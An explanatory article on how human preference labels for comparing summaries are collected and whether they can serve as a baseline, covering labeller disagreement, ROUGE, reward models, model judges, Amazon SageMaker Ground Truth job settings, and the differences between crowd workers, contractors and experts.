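# Human preference labels for judging summaries: how they are collected and whether they can serve as a baseline

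## What it means to label one summary as better than another

Human preference labels record which of two texts people judged to be better. In research on automatic summarisation, a person called a labeller reads a source text and two summaries of it, usually both written by a language model, and picks the better one. This task is called a preference comparison. Labellers may be crowd workers paid a small fee per task, trained contractors or experts. Developers use the labels to train models that write summaries, and researchers use them to check cheaper ways of judging summaries.

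The task looks easy, and often it is. Here is an invented case where it isn't. The source text is a notice from a town council:

> The Harrow Lane library will close on 3 June so that builders can replace its roof. The council expects the work to take eight weeks. Borrowers can return books to the Mill Street branch, which will open on Sundays during the closure. The council will not charge fines on books due in June.

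Two models summarise it.

> Summary A: Harrow Lane library shuts on 3 June for a new roof and should be back in six weeks. Until then, readers can return their books at Mill Street, which is opening on Sundays to help.

> Summary B: Harrow Lane library closes on 3 June. Builders will replace the roof. The work should take eight weeks. Mill Street takes returned books.

Summary A gives the length of the closure as six weeks instead of the eight in the notice. But it reads better than Summary B, and it mentions the Sunday opening, which B leaves out. One careful labeller picks B because borrowers will plan around the length of the closure. Another, equally careful, picks A because she thinks that eight weeks was only an estimate and that someone returning books mostly needs to know where and when to take them. Both read the texts correctly, but they disagree about how much the wrong number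 matters.

Two labellers may both pick summary A, one after noticing an error in it and forgiving it, the other without noticing the error at all. The dataset records the same letter A for both, so nobody who later works with the data can tell the two apart unless the labellers also wrote down their reasons.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "better". If the question had been which summary contains no false statement, there would be no disagreement, because only B qualifies.

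Real datasets contain pairs like this. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI collected comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a woman dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her worries but says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite wrote. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often such splits happen.

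Their instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers were to give more weight to the qualities near the top, but the instructions set no fixed rule for trading one against another. With accuracy third on the list, someone who chose the library summary with the wrong number of weeks could reasonably defend that choice.

### From word overlap to human comparison

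For a long time researchers mostly scored summaries by formula. The best-known family of formulas is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. It needs a reference summary, meaning a summary that a person has written and that serves as the model answer. A program then counts how many words, or short sequences of words, the machine's summary shares with the reference. In its simplest form:

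ROUGE-1 = (words of the reference that also appear in the machine's summary) ÷ (words in the reference)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it can score an incorrect summary above a correct one. Suppose the reference for the library notice reads "Harrow Lane library closes on 3 June for eight weeks while builders replace the roof", which is fifteen words. A machine summary that copies this sentence but changes "eight" to "six" matches fourteen of the fifteen words and scores 93%. Another machine summary reads "The Harrow Lane branch shuts from 3 June; a new roof will take eight weeks." Every statement in it is correct, but it matches only eight words and scores 53%.

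The reference can also be bad, in which case a high ROUGE score means only that a summary closely resembles a poor one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary in a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers suspected a labelling mistake, so they reviewed 143 of these judgments and looked closely at the 20 in which the opening sentences had won by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. This was probably because the references were the "highlights" from the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

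Human labels matter because the summary with the higher ROUGE score is often not the one people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries that labellers had compared and measured how often the labeller's choice also had the higher ROUGE score. This happened about 57% of the time for pairs from models trained to imitate human-written summaries, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from a model trained with human feedback.

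Some of that drop may come from the pairs themselves, since two outputs of one well-tuned model can be hard to tell apart. But the choices were still partly predictable, because a model the researchers trained on the labellers' choices matched them on 62% of the same kind of pairs. ROUGE was also a poor target to optimize. As the researchers generated more summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, quality as judged by labellers peaked earlier and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the models trained on human choices.

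Two years later, ROUGE scores and people's preferences clearly diverged on news as well. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) showed people summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles from three systems. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model given a one-line instruction, scored about 7 ROUGE-L points below earlier leading models, but people clearly preferred its summaries. Researchers had known for years that small ROUGE differences meant little, but they had trusted gaps of 5 points or more, and this larger gap favored the summaries people liked less.

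That argument is mostly over, though ROUGE is still used and can be useful in some cases. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic measures against human ratings on seven datasets. On one set of news summaries, ROUGE-L had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings (1 would mean the same ordering as people, 0 no relation). Overlap measures did badly on long documents. BLEU, a similar count from machine translation, had a correlation of −0.61 for accuracy on scientific papers, so it tended to rank the less accurate summaries higher. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study with 420 human comparisons, ROUGE's agreement with people's choices was between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. That was a harsh test, because the researchers had no proper reference summaries and used the titles of research papers instead.

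### What people do with the labels

Once people's choices had replaced the formula as the thing to match, developers began to train on them directly. The usual method goes through a reward model, which is a model that learns to predict which output people would prefer. It reads a source text and one summary and produces a single number. The difference between two summaries' numbers gives the predicted chance that a labeller would choose A over B:

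P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. For each comparison, training lowers −log P(the summary the labeller chose), which raises the chosen summary's score relative to the other's. The summariser then writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the summariser towards text that scores well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

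This procedure does not include the labeller's reason for preferring a summary. If the label for the library notice is A, training rewards everything in Summary A relative to B, including the mention of six weeks. The hope is that such accidents average out across thousands of comparisons, leaving the general pattern of good summaries.

Judged by the labellers' own preferences, training on feedback worked well. They preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without the feedback. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses the full public release of these comparisons, which contains 177,467 after deduplication, nearly all of them on Reddit posts.

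Researchers also use labels to check model judges, which are language models that decide which of two outputs is better. Model judges are far cheaper than people and are now widely used. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers and several model judges ranked the same six summaries of each text. The researchers then counted how often each judge's preference matched that of the human majority across the fifteen possible pairs. The judges agreed with the majority 71.5% to 84.2% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality being assessed.

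Calculating a figure like that means taking the human majority as correct. Suppose most labellers chose Summary A for the library notice, but a model judge chose B because A gave the wrong number of weeks. That choice would count against the judge.

Some checks need no human labels, but they cover less. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four model judges the same pairs of news summaries twice, in opposite orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the summary in the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. At least one of the two answers must be wrong for each of those pairs. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a judge is right, since a judge that always chose the summary with more commas would also pass. The researchers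 note that they measured self-consistency, not agreement with human preference. Measuring that agreement still requires people, and Amazon Web Services likewise advises customers in *Improve factual consistency with LLM Debates* to calibrate debates between models against human preferences.

### What trust in a label involves

An annotation is one labeller's answer on one item. A label is the single answer recorded for the item after someone combines the annotations. In *SCURank* (2026), for example, three crowd workers compared each pair of summaries, and a summary needed two votes to count as the preferred one; one vote each and one "tie" made a tie. With annotations of A, B and A, the library notice would get the label A, which would not show that the person who caught the error chose B.

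AWS's *Annotation consolidation* defines a label as "a probabilistic estimate of what the true label should be". This definition makes sense for labeling whether a photograph contains a dog. For comparing two summaries, it assumes that a true label exists, which the library example gives some reason to doubt.

Ground truth is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they train or score a model, whether or not those answers are accurate. Stiennon and colleagues defined their "ground-truth task" as producing short summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment, and they hired labellers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. The phrase is also part of the name of Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth, a service for sending labelling tasks to crowd workers, outside firms or a customer's own staff. The labels it returns are ground truth only if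 someone decides to treat them as correct. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

A baseline is the set of human labels against which researchers measure a model or another method of judging. The target is the property that the labels are meant to capture, and changing it can change which of two summaries is better. The AWS example on model debates includes two summaries of an interview about General Motors. One gives the company's 2005 loss as $10.6 billion, the figure in the interview, and the other as $10 billion. If the target is factual consistency, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary, the summary with the exact figure should be preferred. For a reader who only wants the gist, the two are about equal. Studies choose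 different targets and don't always discuss the choice. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of quality and asked people which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know how faithfully a summary conveys a post to someone who cannot read the post.

When people ask whether they can trust human labels, they may have any of three questions in mind.

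If a different group of labellers would have chosen Summary B for the library notice, then the recorded choice of Summary A depends on who happened to be working that day. In that case, a model judge that disagrees with the label has not clearly made a mistake.

Agreement among labellers does not alone show that their answers reflect the intended property. For example, if a researcher wants labels for factual consistency, all ten labellers might wrongly choose Summary A because it reads well and none of them checks the number of weeks.

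The property that labellers are asked to judge may be the wrong one. If every labeller checked every figure, so that the labels followed factual consistency exactly, the summary "Harrow Lane library closes on 3 June" would beat Summary A, despite being of little use to a borrower with books to return. More careful labelling would not help, because the labellers would already be doing what the researcher asked. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its account of the Reddit project, where it said that the method can optimise for a well-defined idea of good behaviour but cannot determine what that idea should be. The company thought that deciding what makes a good summary was "fairly straightforward" compared with harder tasks, although its labellers had split four to three over the wedding dress.

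## How a labelling tool collects the comparison

Suppose a researcher has 600 pairs of summaries like the two of the library notice and wants three people to judge each pair. She needs a web page that shows the texts, people to judge them, and somewhere to store their choices. Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth provides all of this, and Amazon documents the settings in enough detail for an outsider to follow a job from start to finish. Most of the settings are administrative, but a few can change which summary wins.

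### From the manifest to the output file

She starts with an input manifest, a file that lists every item the labellers will see. AWS's *Use input and output data* also describes a streaming version, in which the customer sends in new items while the job is running. Each line of the manifest holds one item. With the texts cut short, the line for the library notice might look like this:

```
{"source": "NOTICE: The Harrow Lane library will close on 3 June ... SUMMARY A: Harrow Lane library shuts on 3 June ... SUMMARY B: Harrow Lane library closes on 3 June ..."}
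```

Next she picks a template, the web page the labellers will work on. The simplest is text classification, which shows one block of text and a list of categories. To use it, she pastes the notice and both summaries into the block and names the categories A and B. A Text Ranking template lets labellers put several texts in order. She can also write a custom page, for example with the notice at the top and the summaries side by side below it. Custom pages used to need two extra programs, one to prepare the items and one to combine the answers. Amazon dropped that requirement in 2024, according to AWS News' *Accelerate custom labeling workflows in Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* (2024).

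The same page contains the instructions, which determine how much of the meaning of "better" is left to the labeller. If labellers were asked only about false statements, the library pair would have a clear answer, but the researcher would not learn which summary a borrower would find more useful.

Then she chooses who will do the work: her own staff, an outside firm or, until September 2026, crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, customers who used Mechanical Turk had to declare that their data contained no personally identifiable information, and a job without the declaration failed. A hospital that wanted to compare summaries of identifiable patient notes therefore had to use its own staff or an outside firm.

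For crowd workers, the customer also set a price per task and a time limit. WS-DL's *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a project in which crowd workers sorted short passages from research papers into three categories for about three cents a label. At that price, 1,800 answers would cost $54 before Amazon's fee. But comparing summaries takes more reading. Someone who spent three minutes on an article and its two summaries would earn 60 cents an hour at three cents a task, and would have a strong incentive to skim. A tight time limit on a long article would also encourage skimming.

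The default for text classification is three workers per item. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* gives the example of a manifest with 600 entries and three workers per entry, which makes 1,800 tasks. Three different people must answer each item, but not necessarily the same three every time. One worker might judge 400 pairs and another only five. The "first answers" in the results therefore don't all come from one person, so a researcher who wants to know how often two particular labellers agree has to match answers by worker identity.

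A queue limits how many tasks workers can see at once. In Amazon's example, the customer sets the limit to 100, and the service adds more tasks as workers finish. A job created through the website has a limit of 1,000. The limit affects the pace of the job but probably not the answers.

After receiving all three answers for an item, the service combines them into one label. By default, it uses expectation maximisation, a statistical method that gives more weight to workers it estimates to be more accurate. The output file records the combined label, and a separate folder stores each worker's answer. The folder is worth saving because it shows who disagreed.

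Automated data labelling, an optional feature, adds a model's labels to the human ones. People label a random sample, the service trains a model on their answers, and the model labels the items on which it is confident enough. People then label some of the rest, and the cycle repeats. AWS sets the confidence threshold so that the model should match human labellers at least 95% of the time. The feature needs at least 1,250 items and does not work with custom pages, so it is unavailable for the 600-item job. If a researcher used it on a larger A-or-B job and then tested a model judge against the results, she would partly be comparing the judge with another model instead of a human baseline. The output marks which labels came from people, so she could filter out the others, but it is simpler to leave the feature off.

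### Order, ties and scales

*SCURank* is a recent example of how researchers fill in these settings. It compared two small summarising models trained on examples ranked by different methods. The study used 30 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with three Mechanical Turk workers per article. Workers needed at least 500 completed tasks, an approval rate of at least 90% and English as their primary language. Each worker saw the article and two summaries in random order, scored both summaries from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, conciseness and completeness, and then chose the better one overall or declared a tie. A summary needed two votes to win.

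The researchers ran this directly on Mechanical Turk. They would have had trouble using SageMaker Ground Truth because, as WS-DL notes, it did not let customers set their own requirements for crowd workers.

Random order protects against a lean towards one side of the page. Suppose that when two summaries are equally good, 60% of labellers pick the one on the left. If all three labellers see the same summary on the left, it wins the majority vote about 65% of the time:

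0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So voting slightly worsens a lean towards one position that labellers share. If the page shuffles the summaries afresh for each labeller, both summaries have an even chance of appearing in the favoured position. Shuffling only from item to item stops either model from gaining an advantage over the whole dataset, but the lean still affects each individual label. With a manifest line like the one above, every labeller sees the same order, so a researcher who wants a fresh shuffle for each labeller has to build it into a custom page and record which summary appeared where.

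Showing every labeller the summaries in the same order can also make them seem to agree more than they do. GPTRank, one of the two ranking methods in the *SCURank* study, uses a language model to rank a set of summaries. The researchers ran it five times and measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.96 when the summaries were always in the same order, but 0.03 when they were shuffled before each run. People may well be much more consistent than that model, but when three labellers see the same layout and agree, the layout may be part of the reason.

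The rule on ties can change a study's headline result. Of the 30 XSum articles, the SCURank-trained model won 12 (40%), the other model won 6 (20%), and 12 (40%) were ties. Leaving out the ties gives the first model a win rate of 67%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 60%. If the page had forced a choice, its win rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on which model won the tied articles. The researchers suspect that XSum produced so many ties because its summaries are short and hard to tell apart. Their voting rule may have added some, since it also counted a three-way split as a tie, even though two of the three workers had a preference.

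Developers who train reward models have a reason to forbid ties, because the usual formula needs a winner and a loser. But when ties are forbidden, a labeller with no preference must still pick one, and a bias towards the left-hand summary would influence those choices most. If the tool allows ties, developers can decide later what to do with them.

A plain choice between A and B also doesn't record how strongly the labeller preferred one summary. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale of confidence instead. A researcher could approximate this in the text classification template with four categories, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the tool only checks whether two answers match, not how close they are. If the three answers on the library pair were "A is much better", "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", two of the three labellers would prefer A, but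 a majority vote would produce no winner because no two answers match. The researcher would have to merge the categories first or write her own rule for combining the answers.

Rating each summary separately causes a different problem. One labeller might give Summary A a 4 and Summary B a 3, while a stricter one gives them a 3 and a 2. They disagree on both scores, although both prefer A. A direct comparison avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the two summaries are good or bad.

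Asking a labeller to rank several summaries yields more comparisons from each reading of the source. Picking the best of five gives four comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others, while ranking all five gives ten. However, a ranking forces the labeller's choices to be consistent. Someone who would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons cannot express that in a ranking, so the researcher never finds out that the choices were unreliable.

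An overall question lets the labeller decide what counts. Her answers to separate questions at least show what she noticed. In the library example, a labeller who scores Summary A high for accuracy has missed the wrong number of weeks, and one who scores it low but still prefers it has forgiven the mistake. Separate scores can also help explain a result. Workers in the *SCURank* study gave the winning model higher average scores on all three qualities, and its lead in completeness was highly significant in both news collections, which may explain why they tended to prefer it overall.

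The extra questions may affect the overall answer, though. Someone who has just scored two summaries for faithfulness is likely to have it in mind when picking a winner. *SCURank* asked for the overall choice last and did not report a version without the scores, so nobody can tell whether the scoring changed any votes.

Whether the labeller reads the source first also matters. Someone who has read the library notice knows that Mill Street is another branch, and may not notice that neither summary says so. Someone who reads the summaries first will probably wonder what Mill Street is. To catch such gaps, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This takes longer, and it makes most sense when the summary's readers won't have the source either.

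### A test with two interfaces

Much of this is reasoning about what could happen. There is little published evidence on how the page changes people's judgments of summaries, and most of the settings above have not been tested directly on this task. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), a small experiment at Google, comes closest to a direct test. It gave six in-house labellers a new page to work on. All six had training and at least six months of experience in judging summaries. Google paid them by the day, whatever their output, so they had no financial reason to rush.

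On the old page, a labeller read an article and five summaries and picked the best one. The summaries came from several language models and from people. The researchers then interviewed the labellers about what was hard and designed a new page around their answers. It was easier to read, and clicking on a word highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries. The researchers also let labellers choose as many good summaries as they liked and rank them. Each version of the page had 500 articles, and three labellers judged each article.

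Labellers agreed less with the new page. Average Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce, was 0.59 on the choice of best summary with the old page and 0.46 with the new one. (The published figures for the fifteen pairs of labellers average 0.57 and 0.44, the same drop.) Work on the new page also took longer.

These results do not show that highlighting is harmful, because the page, the question and the labellers' familiarity with both changed at the same time, and the articles came in two different batches. The labellers had used the old page for six months and had never used the new one. Kappa had risen to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations with the new page, so inexperience probably explains part of the drop. To separate the other causes, the researchers would have needed to try both questions on both pages. They said they planned further experiments that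 would control for the task.

The figures for individual labellers give little reason to blame the highlighting tool for the fall in agreement. The one labeller who never used it was also the only one whose average agreement with the others did not fall. But the labeller who used it most, highlighting 509 words, had a smaller fall than the remaining four. With only six labellers, neither case proves much.

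All six labellers told the researchers that highlighting was useful, though one of them never highlighted anything. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may praise a tool to please the employer who built it. Logs of how labellers use a labelling page are a better guide to designing it than their praise.

The researchers also used those logs to count how often labellers changed their top choice before submitting, and found a significant relationship between these changes and how well labellers agreed. A tool that records these changes can therefore flag doubtful items without asking labellers an extra question, while saving only the final choice, A or B, loses this information.

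The study is a pilot and can't establish which design is best, but it does show that agreement among experienced people doing nominally the same job can shift by 0.13 when the set-up changes. Anyone who quotes 0.59 as the rate at which trained labellers agree about summaries should add that these labellers were picking one of five, on a page they had used for half a year.

### What is left of the service

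Amazon closed several of these services in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Service | What it did | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Ground Truth | Ran labelling jobs that the customer set up | Open to existing customers only, since 30 July 2026 |
| SageMaker Ground Truth Plus | Supplied expert labellers whom Amazon selected for the customer | Closed on 30 June 2026 |
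| Mechanical Turk | Connected customers with crowd workers | Closed on 30 September 2026 |

SageMaker Ground Truth has not shut down, although two notices could suggest that it has. AWS's *Accept or Reject Batches* warned customers that they would lose access to Ground Truth Plus, not Ground Truth itself, after 30 June. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), with updates from 12 November, states that the closure of Mechanical Turk "also applies to SageMaker Ground Truth", meaning that customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers when they create a labelling job. The notice does not end jobs that use other workers.

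Amazon's other lists support this reading. The company put SageMaker Ground Truth into maintenance, which AWS defines as a stage in which existing customers can keep using a service but it gets no new features. AWS lists services with a closing date separately, under *Services in Sunset*. SageMaker Ground Truth is not on that list, which includes announcements up to 29 September 2026. Amazon typically gives about twelve months' notice when it adds a service to the list. Some of its older help pages still list Mechanical Turk as an available workforce, which is out of date.

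An existing customer can therefore still run the 600-item job with its own staff or an outside firm. The manifest, templates, queue and output file are still available, and the results of old jobs remain in the customer's own storage. Saving records is more urgent for researchers who used Mechanical Turk directly, because Amazon will keep their transaction history available only until 28 January 2027.

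New customers need an alternative, but Amazon has not recommended one. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists recommended replacements for many of the affected services, but none for SageMaker Ground Truth or its Mechanical Turk option. *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason for closing the marketplace.

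The software is easier to replace than the people. Label Studio, an open-source labelling program, can show two texts side by side and record a choice, and a simple comparison page is not hard to write. Academic researchers can recruit paid participants through sites such as Prolific. Large AI developers had mostly moved on from Mechanical Turk already. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that they tend to use specialist firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts.

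The closures also make finished studies harder to repeat. The *SCURank* comparison dates from April 2026, and by October nobody could repeat it with workers from the same marketplace. Another team could reuse the articles, the questions and the two-vote rule, but it would have to find labellers elsewhere. If the votes then came out differently, the change of labellers could be one reason.

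## Crowd workers, trained contractors and experts

Different groups of labellers can give different answers to the same question about the same articles and summaries. Crowd workers earn a fee per task, while trained contractors, such as OpenAI's labellers, usually earn an hourly or daily wage and stay long enough to learn the task. Experts already know about summarisation or the subject of the text.

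Researchers mostly screen crowd workers by how many tasks they have done on the marketplace and how often customers approved the work. Contractors may have to pass a test on the task itself. An expert's qualification is usually a degree, a job or a publication.

Paying by the task rewards skimming, and a higher fee doesn't necessarily help. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tried several fees for judging a summary and rejected more of the work at 10 cents than at 7. They suspected that the higher fee attracted people who cared mainly about the money. But both fees were tiny, so the result is little evidence of what a proper wage would do.

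Collecting three answers for each of 600 pairs would take 90 hours at three minutes an answer, and would cost $1,080 before fees at $12 an hour. Doctors need far longer to judge clinical summaries. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), senior physicians took a median of 9.8 minutes to read a patient's notes and score one summary, and junior physicians took 10.9. At ten minutes an answer, 1,800 answers would take doctors 300 hours.

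### Two direct comparisons

Gillick and Liu tested whether cheap labellers could reproduce an expert ranking. They used summaries from a 2009 competition at the Text Analysis Conference, where each system wrote 100 words about ten news articles. Experts had already scored the entries from 1 to 10, with one expert per summary. Gillick and Liu picked eight systems and had two Mechanical Turk workers score each summary on 44 topics, for $55 in all. To save time, the workers judged each summary against two reference summaries and never saw the articles.

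The researchers accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 96%, and they rejected the work of anyone who finished a task in under 25 seconds, which removed nearly 30% of the tasks. Two workers scoring the same summary for overall quality still differed by 2.4 points on average. The experts weren't entirely consistent either. The competition entries included 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the expert gave both copies the same overall score only 53% of the time, though the two scores were usually within a point of each other.

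One of the eight systems copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, and the workers ranked it first. Both groups judged it the best written. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating content from readability, which seems right for this system. But the workers ranked the other seven systems in the same order as the experts, except for swapping two adjacent systems whose average scores from the workers differed by 0.04 points.

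That order was fragile. Differences between systems accounted for only 5% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with 13% for the experts. Differences between workers accounted for 44% of the crowd's variation. Gillick and Liu had also tried preference comparisons before settling on scores. A single worker would often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, an inconsistency that a ranking would have hidden.

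A later study, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), tested crowd workers under better conditions. It collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both groups saw the article and received the same instructions. The crowd workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, and they earned an average of $12 an hour.

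At first, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing their colleagues' scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise came from correcting mistakes, and some may have come from experts moving their scores towards their colleagues'. Comparing the 0.71 with the crowd's 0.49 would be unfair because the crowd workers had no second round.

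| | Five crowd workers | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first round | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Alpha after review | No review | 0.71 |
| Variation in scores due to the system | About 1% | 18% to 34% |

The last row comes from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), which reanalysed the released scores. The experts saw large differences between systems, with average consistency running from 3.27 for the worst to 4.99 for the best. The crowd's scores hardly distinguished the systems, since 1% is about what shuffled scores would give. A ranking built from the crowd's scores would be mostly noise, so any agreement with the experts' ranking would be largely due to chance.

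The two groups also disagreed about individual summaries. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the groups' average scores. For example, one summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover is factually correct but contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

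Other researchers have calculated the agreement differently and reached results that seem contradictory. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement between experts and crowd workers was highest for relevance, at 0.25. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, got an alpha of −0.39 for fluency. The negative value is probably due to alpha also penalising differences in the level of the scores, rather than to the crowd preferring less fluent summaries. The experts gave nearly every system more than 4.4 for fluency, so a crowd that scored everything around the middle of the scale would get a negative alpha however it ranked the summaries.

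The workers weren't clicking at random. Narayanan found that one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Neither summary length nor a general impression of quality shared with the experts explained this agreement. It is odd that workers who agreed this well saw no difference between 16 systems, some of them plainly bad. The data would look much like this if someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, which would be worth checking before blaming the workers. Narayanan doesn't identify a cause and points out that the reanalysis doesn't show that either the workers or the experts were right.

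When human scores serve as a baseline, it matters a great deal which group gave them. The largest model judge Narayanan tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd's. A researcher with only one set of labels would have called the judge fairly good or useless, depending on the set.

Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate model judges and found that few give separate labels from two groups on the same items. *LongEval* (2023) has a smaller comparison that includes contractors. The researchers planted errors in summaries and asked people to spot them. Mechanical Turk workers with the "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time. This was a qualification test, not a full study, but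 because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could measure accuracy and not just agreement.

### What "expert" means

The three experts in *SummEval* had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. That is a reasonable background for judging news summaries, but far from what many readers would picture an expert having. *LongEval* surveys 43 papers on summarising long texts. Seventeen used experts, often graduate students, and 16 didn't specify who their labellers were.

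Recent papers use the word "expert" just as loosely. The experts in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), who judged summaries about products, were three male students aged 24 to 32 who worked on opinion summarisation. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) had three "domain experts" assess machine-written surveys of research on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. All were AI researchers, and the paper says it did not recruit a specialist for each topic or ask the three to check every technical claim. They could judge whether a survey was well organised, but they might have missed a plausible mistake about another field.

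In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) built a set of model summaries of melanoma trials, with the supporting phrases marked in each abstract. The paper calls the result expert evidence, although a medical student did the work, at the local student rate, and dermatologists only reviewed the guidelines and settled difficult cases. The student seems to have done well. A second person from the same lab relabelled 20 of the 152 articles, and chance-corrected agreement on which sentences mattered averaged 0.80. Agreement was at least 0.93 for facts the abstract states almost word for word, such as who funded the trial, but 0.44 for identifying the comparison treatment.

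Practising doctors don't always agree either. For *PERCS* (2025), two physicians checked 420 sentences from medical summaries against a list of error types and reached an alpha of 0.99. For *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per answer, checking statements against patients' records, with three clinicians per statement. They agreed on 88.5% of short claims from machine-written text but only 66.6% of whole sentences from human-written text. Searching a whole record for something that may not be there is harder than checking a sentence against a list, even for doctors.

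Seniority may not matter much. The junior and senior physicians' scores for clinical summaries did not differ significantly, although the comparison covered only 48 summaries and could have missed a small difference.

Subject knowledge helps people notice differences between summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists read four summaries for each question, three from language models and one from a colleague. They identified the colleague's summary 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Only those who identified it correctly mentioned factual correctness or AI mistakes as clues. But they ranked the colleague's summary first only 52% of the time, and one reviewer who had recognised it thought a model's summary was more useful because it gave dosing ranges. A layperson could have liked that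 summary too, but would have had trouble checking the doses.

Checking a summary of the library notice takes no expert, only someone who looks.

### Labellers who ask a language model

Crowd workers can now hand the task to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers did so when asked to write summaries. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and obtained 46 distinct summaries.

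To detect AI use, the researchers trained a classifier on human texts from before ChatGPT and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It classified 99% of the test examples correctly. Of the 46 new summaries, it gave 21 (46%) at least a 50% probability of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. The well-known range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from applying two cut-offs to the same 46 texts. With margins of error, the estimates run from 20% to 61%.

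The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Pasting alone was weak evidence of ChatGPT use, since many workers pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them. The classifier's 99% score came from tests on texts written entirely by people or entirely by ChatGPT, and a summary that a worker drafted and ChatGPT tidied up would fall between the two. Nobody confirmed how the workers had produced their summaries.

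A more basic problem is that the method needs text to examine, but in a preference comparison, a labeller who asks a chatbot which summary is better submits only a click.

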